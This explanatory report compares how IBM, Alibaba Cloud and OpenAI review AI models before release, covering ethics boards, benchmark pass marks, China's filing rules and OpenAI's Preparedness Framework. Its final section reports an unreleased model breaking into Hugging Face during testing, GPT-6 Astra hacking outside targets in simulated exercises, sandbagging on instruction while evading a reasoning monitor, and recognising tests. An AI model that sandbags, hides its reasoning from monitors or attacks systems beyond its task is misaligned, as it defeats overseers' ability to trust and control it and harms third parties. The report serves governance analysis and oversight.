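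AWS publishes far more advice for its customers. It recommends ways to assess risk, test for bias and keep people involved in important decisions, and it sells filters that customers can put around a model. For example, it might advise a company building a hiring program on AWS to test the program on the company's own applicants and have a recruiter check the results. The advice is sound, but it isn't evidence that Amazon requires the same steps of its own teams, and in most cases customers can ignore it.

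## IBM: a central ethics board that reviews uses

IBM sells AI mainly to companies and governments. It trains the fairly small Granite models, rents out models through its watsonx platform, and builds custom systems for clients through its consulting business. Unlike Microsoft, Google and Amazon, it has no published framework for severe risks. A central ethics board runs its best-known review, which considers proposed uses of AI. IBM also runs data checks and safety tests on Granite models, and has published more about those than about the board's decisions.

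### The board and the people around it

IBM created its AI Ethics Board in 2019 and later renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. IBM says the board now provides governance and standards for AI and other new technologies such as quantum computing. Its co-chairs are Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, and Betsy Greytok, a lawyer. According to Gartner's *Betsy Greytok*, she works in the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology and was previously a lawyer for the part of IBM that sells foundation models.

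Board members come from across the company. In a review of the board's first five years, IBM (2024) quoted several of them, including the chief sustainability officer, a senior researcher and the general manager for data and AI software products. The general manager knows the products well but also has an interest in launching them. IBM doesn't say whether members step aside when the board considers their own work.

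IBM described four other groups in 2023:

- **The Policy Advisory Committee** consists of senior leaders who oversee the board and help decide how much risk the company will tolerate.
- **AI Ethics Focal Points** are trained representatives in the business units, who screen proposals and send some to the board.
- **The AI Ethics Project Office** helps set the board's agendas and passes information between the groups.
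- **The Advocacy Network** is made up of employees who promote the company's principles among their colleagues.

### From a proposal to a decision

Suppose an IBM consulting team wants to build a program that ranks job applicants for a client. The team's focal point is the first person to check the project for ethical problems. According to IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, focal points can handle low-risk cases themselves, while higher-risk cases get a formal risk assessment. Focal points forward projects to the ethics board "as necessary".

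The assessment covers the data behind the system, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it for a harmful purpose that nobody intended. For the hiring program, a reviewer might ask whether it learned from the client's past hiring decisions, which may have been biased, and whether the client could later use the same rankings to choose whom to lay off.

The review ends with guardrails for the project. IBM doesn't list the guardrails the board can require, but for this program they might include comparing scores between groups, having a recruiter make the final decision, and using the client's contract to ban other uses.

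Unlike Microsoft, which has published criteria for its Sensitive Uses review, IBM hasn't published criteria for sending a case to the board, so a lot depends on the focal point. A focal point inside the business unit will hear about a project early and understand it well, but may be reluctant to hold up a colleague's sale. One check is that all employees can see the results of the board's reviews, according to IBM (2023). A focal point can look up how the board handled an earlier hiring project, for example, and colleagues can notice if a similar one never reached the board. People outside IBM can't look up past reviews or notice when a project has been missed.

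It is also unclear whether the board can refuse a project. IBM says the board "oversees governance and decision-making" on the development and use of AI, which suggests it can. But none of IBM's descriptions of the process mentions a veto, an appeal or a project the board turned down. Even without a veto, the board could probably stop some projects by setting conditions the team can't meet. IBM doesn't publish the number of cases the board reviews, so outsiders know even less about its workload than about Microsoft's.

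### The withdrawal from facial recognition

IBM's best-known refusal came in June 2020, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of the US Congress that the company had stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software. He said IBM opposed using such technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling and violations of human rights.

The case shows that IBM will give up a product because of how people might use it, but it is better evidence of the leaders' power to do so than of the board's. The chief executive made the announcement, and IBM left the episode out of its review of the board's first five years. The case also doesn't show a focal point screening a proposal or the board voting on one.

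IBM applies similar limits to its customers. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, a set of answers IBM gave Stanford researchers in 2025, quotes the company's terms for watsonx. Customers may not use the models for mass surveillance, racial profiling, or fully automated decisions that affect a person's legal rights. Under the terms, the service also isn't intended for uses the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, and IBM asks customers planning such a use to contact its privacy office.

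IBM would find it hard to detect a customer who ignored these terms. It told the Stanford researchers that it doesn't log what customers type into models on watsonx and has no data on how outsiders use Granite. Not logging prompts protects confidential business information, but it means the board mostly reviews projects that IBM's own staff propose. A client that builds its own hiring program may never come to the board's attention. IBM cites a customer's job-matching system, built on Granite, as an example of the model's benefits, but doesn't say whether anyone at IBM reviewed it.

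### How IBM clears the data for Granite

The review of a Granite model begins with its training data. IBM removes code whose licence doesn't allow free reuse, and it blocks websites known for pirated or harmful material. It then filters out malware, hate speech and profanity. According to IBM, staff label each document with details such as its licence status, and the document storage system connects to the company's general data review. IBM also uses a list of state-backed disinformation sites from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources.

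This is a more thorough check on data than Microsoft, Google or Amazon describes in its release rules. IBM has a commercial reason to do this, because it promises to cover watsonx customers against copyright claims over Granite's output. Clean data also helps with safety, but a model can still learn to do harmful things from legal material, such as a licensed chemistry textbook.

IBM then trains the model to handle sensitive questions. Its staff have written about 80 policies on how Granite should answer, and they generate example conversations for each one. When a safety benchmark exposes a weakness, they create more examples to correct it.

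### A published pass mark

IBM told the Stanford researchers that every Granite model must average at least 0.8 on AttaQ, IBM's own set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. Higher scores indicate safer answers, and IBM must improve any model that scores below 0.8 before releasing it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have not published a numerical pass mark for their models.

The questions cover seven risks:

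- explicit content;
- deception;
- discrimination;
- harmful information;
- violence;
- substance abuse; and
- leaks of personal information.

Granite 3.0 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, averaged about 0.85. Its lowest score was 0.81, for leaks of personal information. IBM has published the questions, so anyone can download the model and repeat the test.

The rule applies only to the average, which can hide a serious weakness. A model that scored 0.9 on six risks and 0.3 on discrimination would average 0.81 and pass. A minimum score for each risk would fix this, and Granite 3.0 8B would have met a minimum of 0.8. IBM also hadn't checked whether its benchmark questions appeared in the training data for the Granite 3 models. If they did, a good score might partly reflect prior exposure to the questions.

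The seven risks don't include weapons or cyberattacks by name, although some questions about "harmful information" may involve them. IBM also doesn't measure these risks before safety training, because the model can't yet follow instructions well enough for the test. The published scores measure how safely a finished model answers, but not what it could do if someone removed its refusals. This gap is significant for Granite because IBM releases the weights and anyone can retrain them.

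### Outside checks and the final release

Staff start testing early versions of a model during training. IBM runs final evaluations and red teaming before launch, and sends the weights to launch partners about a week ahead so they can prepare their platforms. IBM doesn't say who gives the final approval. The director of model safety, whose group makes up about a quarter of the model team, reports to the same vice president as the people who train the models. That vice president probably faces the same conflict between safety and deadlines as Amazon's head of model development.

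IBM has paid two security companies, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack some Granite models before release. Robust Intelligence supplied an automated tool, and HiddenLayer manually tested a Granite model that works with images. Both report their results to IBM. IBM named no government testers, and it said it didn't work with AI safety institutes on evaluating Granite after release.

IBM later invited outside researchers to look for jailbreaks through HackerOne, which runs such programs, and offered up to $100,000 in total rewards. The researchers had to attack Granite while a separate model, Granite Guardian, checked prompts and answers for harmful content. IBM reports that 0.03% of attacks in a standard test succeeded against the two models together. This is a reasonable way to test the setup IBM recommends to businesses, but people who download Granite can run it without Guardian.

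IBM also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the management system behind its Granite language models. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the auditor, Schellman, finished in under three months and found no failures to meet the standard. The certificate covers IBM's procedures, not any model's test results. IBM also scored 95% on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which measures disclosure rather than safety.

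These accounts mostly describe older models. IBM released Granite 4.2 in August 2026 for use in agents that write software, run commands and operate other tools. IBM's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* contains no safety results. It says IBM is working with the company Hirundo on removing undesirable behaviour from trained models, but describes this as future work. IBM's current safety page, *Granite trust, safety and security*, says the company tests its language models with single prompts and with longer attacks that adapt to the model's replies. It also says the models go through legal and ethical clearances, but doesn't say who grants them or whether the Responsible Technology Board is involved.

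### The missing frontier framework

IBM signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework for severe risks. In response, it published *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), a short summary of its existing governance. The document covers IBM's principles, its governance framework for AI ethics and the four steps of its work on Granite, from preparing data to continuous feedback and improvement. It contains no capability thresholds and doesn't specify what test result would make IBM stop developing a model.

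METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of company frameworks, says that IBM summarised its practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". IBM doesn't appear to have published one since, and hasn't given a reason. It says its existing approach "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". That may be true of general aims such as testing and openness, but the commitments also call for each company to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable.

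The most likely explanation is that IBM's models are small. IBM estimates that training Granite 3.0 8B took about 5.7 × 10²³ computing operations, about one-eighteenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. The largest Granite 4.2 model has 30 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, IBM would have to train that model on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. It trained Granite 3.0 8B on 12 trillion. The token estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, but Granite 4.2 is probably still well below the threshold.

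People can already download stronger open models, so a small model is unlikely to add much danger, and the missing framework probably makes little difference to safety today. But IBM could easily address the gap by publishing a page stating that its models are below the frontier, which measurements support that, and what size or test score would trigger a full assessment. METR has drafted an example framework for companies in this position. Without such a commitment, nobody outside IBM can tell when the company would start testing for severe risks, and Granite is becoming more capable at the kind of software work that matters for cyberattacks.

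### What the board can catch and what it can miss

A review of uses can find problems that no test of the model would reveal. Granite might refuse every request to insult women and still power a hiring program that marks down applicants with career gaps, many of whom took time off to raise children. To find that problem, someone has to look at the client's data and how the program uses it to rank applicants. The board can also ask whether anyone should build a system at all. More accurate facial recognition would do better on tests, but it could make mass surveillance easier.

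The board has a harder time spotting dangers that come from the model itself. A proposal for a customer service agent might accurately describe its users and purpose without revealing that the agent obeys hidden instructions, the risk Microsoft tested for in Copilot Cowork. The project team may not know this either. Someone has to attack the agent to find out, and a high AttaQ score is little help because AttaQ tests for harmful answers, not harmful actions.

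The release of a model's weights is even harder to review for a board that works from proposals, because people who download Granite don't have to tell IBM what they plan to do with it. Its open licence also doesn't restrict how the model behaves. The board could review the decision to publish, but it would then need to know what the most harmful users could do with the model after removing its safeguards, which IBM's published tests don't measure.

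## Alibaba Cloud: company review followed by government filing

Alibaba Cloud, the cloud division of the Chinese company Alibaba, sells access to the group's Qwen models. Alibaba also offers Qwen directly to consumers and has released more than 400 Qwen models for anyone to download. Alibaba's staff review the models first. Before offering one to the public in mainland China, the company usually also needs a filing number from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which can refuse to issue one.

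### The technology ethics committee

Alibaba has a Technology Ethics Governance Committee for the whole group. According to Alibaba Cloud, the committee began with seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy alongside Alibaba's own researchers, lawyers and compliance staff. Cheng Li, then chief technology officer, led the committee and wanted it to become "a gatekeeper for tech innovation". In its latest account, Alibaba doesn't say whether outsiders still sit on it.

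*2026 阿里巴巴環境、社會和治理報告* (2026), Alibaba's annual environmental, social and governance report, describes the company review. Each business has its own ethics group and writes detailed rules under three company-wide documents, but Alibaba gives only the titles of those documents. Reviewers identify and assess a project's risks to things like human dignity, public order and health. The procedure depends on the technology and the level of risk.

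The review also covers model weights, datasets and code that Alibaba plans to release openly, because they spread widely and are hard to trace afterwards. This is a sensible rule for a company that publishes so many models. But Alibaba doesn't say what the reviewers can demand, how many projects they have refused or who approves a Qwen release.

Alibaba describes one clear veto, which lets security experts reject the design of a cloud product after examining its network, its software and the separation between customers' data. Nothing suggests that they can also reject a model because of how it behaves.

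Cybersecurity staff report directly to the board's Compliance and Risk Committee. A management group, the Sustainability Steering Committee, handles technology ethics along with supply chains and diversity, according to Alibaba's *Responsible tech for a sustainable future*. An ethical objection to a model must therefore pass through an extra layer of management before reaching the directors.

### What Alibaba publishes about testing Qwen

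Alibaba filters Qwen's training data, trains the model to respond safely to risky requests, and tests it against various risks and attack methods. Its S-Eval framework divides the risks into eight areas and 102 types. Alibaba has also released YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, a filter model that works in 25 languages and outputs an explanation when it flags something. More than 3,000 people took part in an AI security contest that included tens of thousands of attacks and defences.

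In this account, Alibaba gives no test scores for any Qwen model and no minimum score for release. IBM has published both for Granite. The more precise requirements for Qwen come from the government's procedure.

### Who must file

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a safety assessment and a filing from any provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase is vague, but a public chatbot is an obvious example. 解 and 赵 (2023) call the assessment and filing the core regulatory requirements for such products in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun.

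Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that providers make two filings. One describes the algorithm and goes to the central CAC. Providers can submit it up to ten working days after a service starts. The other covers the generative AI service and goes through the CAC's provincial office. This filing is more demanding because officials test the service.

An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs a lighter registration with the local office. For example, if a travel company adds a chatbot that runs on a filed Qwen model, it registers the chatbot but doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report.

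By October 31, 2026, providers had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. Providers completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

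### From self-assessment to filing number

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local government guide, sets out the procedure for a full filing:

1. The company gets a form from the provincial CAC office.
2. It assesses its own service and writes a safety report. It also prepares information about its training data, its user agreement, its privacy policy, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
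3. It gives officials test accounts, some with its additional moderation and some without.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
5. The central CAC reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. It issues a filing number if the service passes. If not, the company has to file again.

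The accounts without moderation are valuable because they let officials distinguish a model that behaves well from one that depends on its filters.

The self-assessment covers the training data, the model and the protections around the service, such as complaint channels, limits for children and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training.

### The pass marks

The test requirements are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it was written partly to support the filing system, so a company that ignores it would probably struggle to get a filing number. Alibaba Cloud was one of the drafting organisations.

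| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% acceptable |
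| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Companies must also reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They should update the question banks at least once a month.

A 90% pass mark allows one bad answer in ten, but the test questions concentrate on risky subjects, so ordinary users should see far fewer bad answers. The mark applies to the model's own output, before any filter changes or blocks it.

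Suppose Alibaba tests a new Qwen model on 1,000 questions and reviewers find a listed risk in 87 of the answers. The other 913 are acceptable, so the model scores 91.3% and passes this check. It could have given 13 more bad answers and still passed.

A model can do terribly on one subject without losing much of its overall score. The question bank has to include only 50 questions on gender discrimination. If the company draws 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000, it will pick about 25 of those 50. The model could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. IBM's average for Granite can also hide poor results on one subject.

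The standard also doesn't set how hard the questions must be. Each company builds its own question banks, so a company with easy questions can reach 90% with a worse model. The officials' tests should limit this, but the Guangzhou guide doesn't specify the questions or pass marks for those tests.

Alibaba's *Business integrity* reports that Qwen models were among the first to receive "enhanced-level compliance certification" under this standard. The standard has a few optional items but no enhanced level, and Alibaba doesn't explain the term or say which versions of Qwen were certified. The certificate is some evidence that Alibaba met the requirements, but it can't replace test results for a particular model.

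### Which risks the tests cover

The Standardization Administration of China lists 31 risks in five groups:

- **Violations of "socialist core values"** (8), including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and spreading false information.
- **Discrimination** (9), such as by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- **Commercial violations** (5), such as copyright infringement and disclosure of trade secrets.
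- **Violations of other people's rights** (7), including harm to their health, reputation or privacy.
- **Unsuitability for sensitive services** (2), meaning inaccurate or unhelpful answers in areas such as medicine and finance.

Most of these, apart from the political ones, would come under a responsible AI framework at an American company. None of the 31 refers by name to biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research or loss of control. A question about making a bomb might come under terrorism, violence or content that other laws prohibit, and the model would be expected to refuse it.

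Like IBM's AttaQ questions, though, the tests measure how safely a model answers, not its underlying abilities. The standard has no capability thresholds and doesn't call for uplift studies or harder tests for stronger models. It judges what a model writes or draws, so an agent could pass and still be capable of breaking into a computer network. The filing therefore covers very little of what Microsoft, Google and Amazon test under their frontier frameworks.

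Alibaba could fill this gap with its own rules, but it doesn't appear to have published a frontier safety framework. At most, some of S-Eval's 102 risk types may concern weapons or hacking.

### Updates, open weights and services abroad

Alibaba said in its 2026 annual report that it had released three updates to the Qwen family within three months. The standard requires a company to repeat its in-house assessment after an important update, but doesn't define "important" or require officials to test the model again. The CAC reported only one changed filing for September and October 2026, alongside 133 new ones. Some companies may file major updates as new services, but many updates probably go out without another full government review.

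The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, which leaves several kinds of release outside the procedure:

- **Open weights.** Putting weights online for download isn't in itself a public content service, so it apparently needs no filing. Anyone who builds a public Chinese chatbot from those weights has to file or register it. Alibaba's ethics review may therefore be the only check on the weights themselves.
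- **Services for businesses.** A bank that gives Qwen only to its own employees is outside the rules. A bank that puts Qwen in its customer app may not be. Selling through a programming interface doesn't exempt Alibaba Cloud, because the standard counts companies that do this as service providers.
- **Services abroad.** Alibaba Cloud doesn't need a Chinese filing to offer a model only in Singapore, or even in Hong Kong, which the rules treat as outside the mainland. Local laws such as the EU AI Act may apply instead.

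A dangerous open-weight model could therefore reach users worldwide without a Chinese official testing it, even though a fairly harmless public chatbot in Guangzhou would go through two rounds of review.

### What changed in 2026

In 2026 China issued measures for AI services that imitate a human personality, according to another Han Kun analysis, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The draft, which Huanqiu reproduced in *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), covered services that interact emotionally with the public in mainland China. The new filings in the latest CAC notice include one such service and three services that run on phones.

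Regulators also stepped up enforcement, especially of the rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties for apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI. It also describes a new AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September, which extends to agents and open-source models. Earlier versions were guidance, so the new one probably doesn't create an approval step for open weights.

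App stores help enforce the rules. In July 2023 a leading store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT that lacked the required Chinese licence. In November 2026 Apple added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

### The arguments for and against

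The best argument for the Chinese procedure is that the people who want to launch a service don't make the final decision. Alibaba's managers need a filing number from the government, even when a launch is urgent. At Amazon, by contrast, the executive in charge of developing a model helps decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

Fixed pass marks also make it harder to relax the standard for a promising product. Because they apply to every company, Alibaba can't argue that a rival's weaker safeguards justify weakening its own. The limit on unnecessary refusals also helps, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

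The most serious objection to the procedure is that it is also a system of political censorship. Each political risk needs at least 50 test questions, compared with 20 for a privacy risk. An accurate answer about official corruption could fail because it harms "the national image". A model should also answer some questions about China's political system and heroes, so it can't simply refuse to discuss these subjects.

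A government could keep the outside approval and replace the political questions with tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but the approving authority could still use its power to block models that criticise the government. Published reasons and a right of appeal would make that abuse harder. The Guangzhou guide describes neither an appeal nor a deadline for a decision. The CAC's notice gives the number of services that passed but not the number refused, so, like Microsoft's review counts, it doesn't show how strict the process is.

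The public also sees little of what companies submit. Alibaba has to give officials information about its training data, but Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gave it zero for disclosing how it acquired Qwen3's data.

It is also uncertain how strictly officials apply the standard. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, doubts that the standard's tougher requirements can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they update their models.

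## OpenAI: an advisory group reviews and company leaders decide

OpenAI trains the GPT models and sells them through ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and a programming interface for developers. Its rules for severe risks specify who recommends a release, who decides and who can reverse the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI applied these rules to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at its highest danger level.

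### The version in force

OpenAI's rules are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No rewritten version appears to be public, so version 2 is probably still in force as of December 2026.

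In May 2026, OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which has the same name as Microsoft's. It explains how OpenAI's practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. A companion document includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no thresholds for either risk, although OpenAI still calls it the foundation of its approach.

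### How OpenAI chooses the risks it tracks

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. That is far above California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at just over 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is:

- **plausible**, with an identifiable way for AI to cause the harm;
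- **measurable**, so that tests can follow how close a model is to it;
- **severe**, under the definition above;
- **net new**, meaning people couldn't do the same thing at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021; and
- **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning the harm is immediate or nobody could stop it once it began.

OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It studies five others as "research categories", including nuclear and radiological weapons, the ability to undermine safeguards, and sandbagging. Research categories have no thresholds that would stop a release, but they can still affect a release. For example, if a model has a dangerous tracked capability and can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would still work.

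Version 2 dropped persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI argues that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond but thinks this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking the risk. The first version had described a critical level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief, which could plausibly cause enormous harm. OpenAI's criteria also make persuasion easy to leave out, because it is hard to measure and its effects may build up slowly.

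### High and Critical capability

Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while one with Critical capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
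| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

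OpenAI must protect a High model's weights during development. For a High model in the first two categories, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. If a model has High cyber capability, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale, because a model that can break out of its test environment could do damage inside the company.

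Under the framework, a model with Critical capability requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework does not detail these safeguards, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

### From test results to a recommendation

The review covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as some agents it uses only internally. It works as follows:

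1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. They use the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses.
2. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has reached a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study.
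3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

Test scores don't automatically determine a model's rating. The advisory group can reasonably discount a score from a faulty test, but it can also explain away an unwelcome result.

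The Safeguards Report is close to a safety case, but it has to meet a vague standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Two reviewers could agree that a filter stops 95% of attacks and still disagree about whether that is enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman complains that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards meet this standard.

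### Who can overrule whom

The Safety Advisory Group can't block a release. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person they designate, can reject the group's recommendation and accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group can't stop a launch by delaying its advice.

Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. A member who often objects could therefore lose the position within a year. The group is a useful source of expert advice, but its dependence on leadership makes it a weak check on a chief executive who is determined to launch.

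The board is the stronger check because it can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework doesn't require the committee to approve a model before release. If the board acts after release, OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

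Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Some employees could therefore find out if leadership overruled the group, although the framework doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public. Employees can also report suspected violations.

### How GPT-6 Astra became a Critical model

During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company then tightened its controls on training and testing.

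On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It released Astra 16 days after announcing the rewrite, apparently without publishing a new version. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards required at the Critical level, so OpenAI may have met the rule that it specify them before continuing. But it was settling the requirements while preparing to release the first model that had to meet them, when a company has the most reason to choose requirements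 it can satisfy.

OpenAI has since moved towards stricter rules for training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this.

### What the Astra tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and below High for AI self-improvement.

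**Cybersecurity.** OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety but gave the model no ideas or directions. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. It also built a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours, using previously unknown flaws.

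The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used those results to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the more cautious one.

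**Biology.** The High rating depends on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model may be able to answer a question it refuses. This adjustment raised Astra's score on one test from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold. With the adjustment, Astra passed three of the four thresholds.

Four other tests checked for Critical capability, such as predicting how well coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. Astra stayed below all four thresholds. OpenAI calls them preliminary and set three of them partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, which makes the result less certain.

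**AI self-improvement.** Astra solved 78% of 41 debugging problems from OpenAI's research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. This score was below the company's threshold. The other tests covered tasks such as improving the training of a small model. They don't directly measure how much Astra speeds up OpenAI's researchers, which is what the High threshold describes.

The tests also showed that a model might score low on purpose without being caught. OpenAI told Astra to answer some questions about dangerous knowledge wrongly and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it hid its abilities in the real tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour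 reliably, which weakens the evidence for every rating below Critical.

### Astra's safeguards and the grounds for release

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and added several other layers of protection:

- A fast classifier looks for conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a second model blocks dangerous answers.
- Staff can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help.
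- Vetted security teams get access to abilities that other users don't.
- A separate monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can pause a conversation if the model seems to be acting against its user's wishes.

Under the normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that involved writing a trial attack on a known flaw, compared with 92% in the scheme for vetted defenders. The ordinary version is therefore safer mainly because of its safeguards, and anyone who gets around them could use a very capable hacking tool.

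Four private firms also tested those safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 83% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's answers to the other 17% may vary widely in severity.

The most debatable part of the decision is that OpenAI released Astra after finding that its monitors had become worse at detecting misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. OpenAI was confident enough to do so because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of 54,218 internal OpenAI coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

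The UK AI Security Institute found more worrying behaviour in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days to test Astra. It found that Astra often mentioned being tested, and did so in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore warned that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

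OpenAI's simulation partly eases that concern, because the improvement remained when staff removed cases where either model mentioned a test. But OpenAI was relying on better behaviour to make up for weaker monitoring, and good behaviour is harder to establish when a model can recognise tests.

According to the card, the Safety Advisory Group drew on the internal Safeguards Report for its recommendation, as did OpenAI's leaders when they decided the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI published a summary of that report but not the recommendation. It didn't name the person who made the decision or describe a review by the board committee. Readers can therefore examine much of the evidence but can't tell whether anyone in the group disagreed. Companies that sell the model through their own clouds may add further checks.

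In November, after Astra's release, OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work as embedded assessors, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Short testing periods limited some outside work on Astra, and longer access could help with that.

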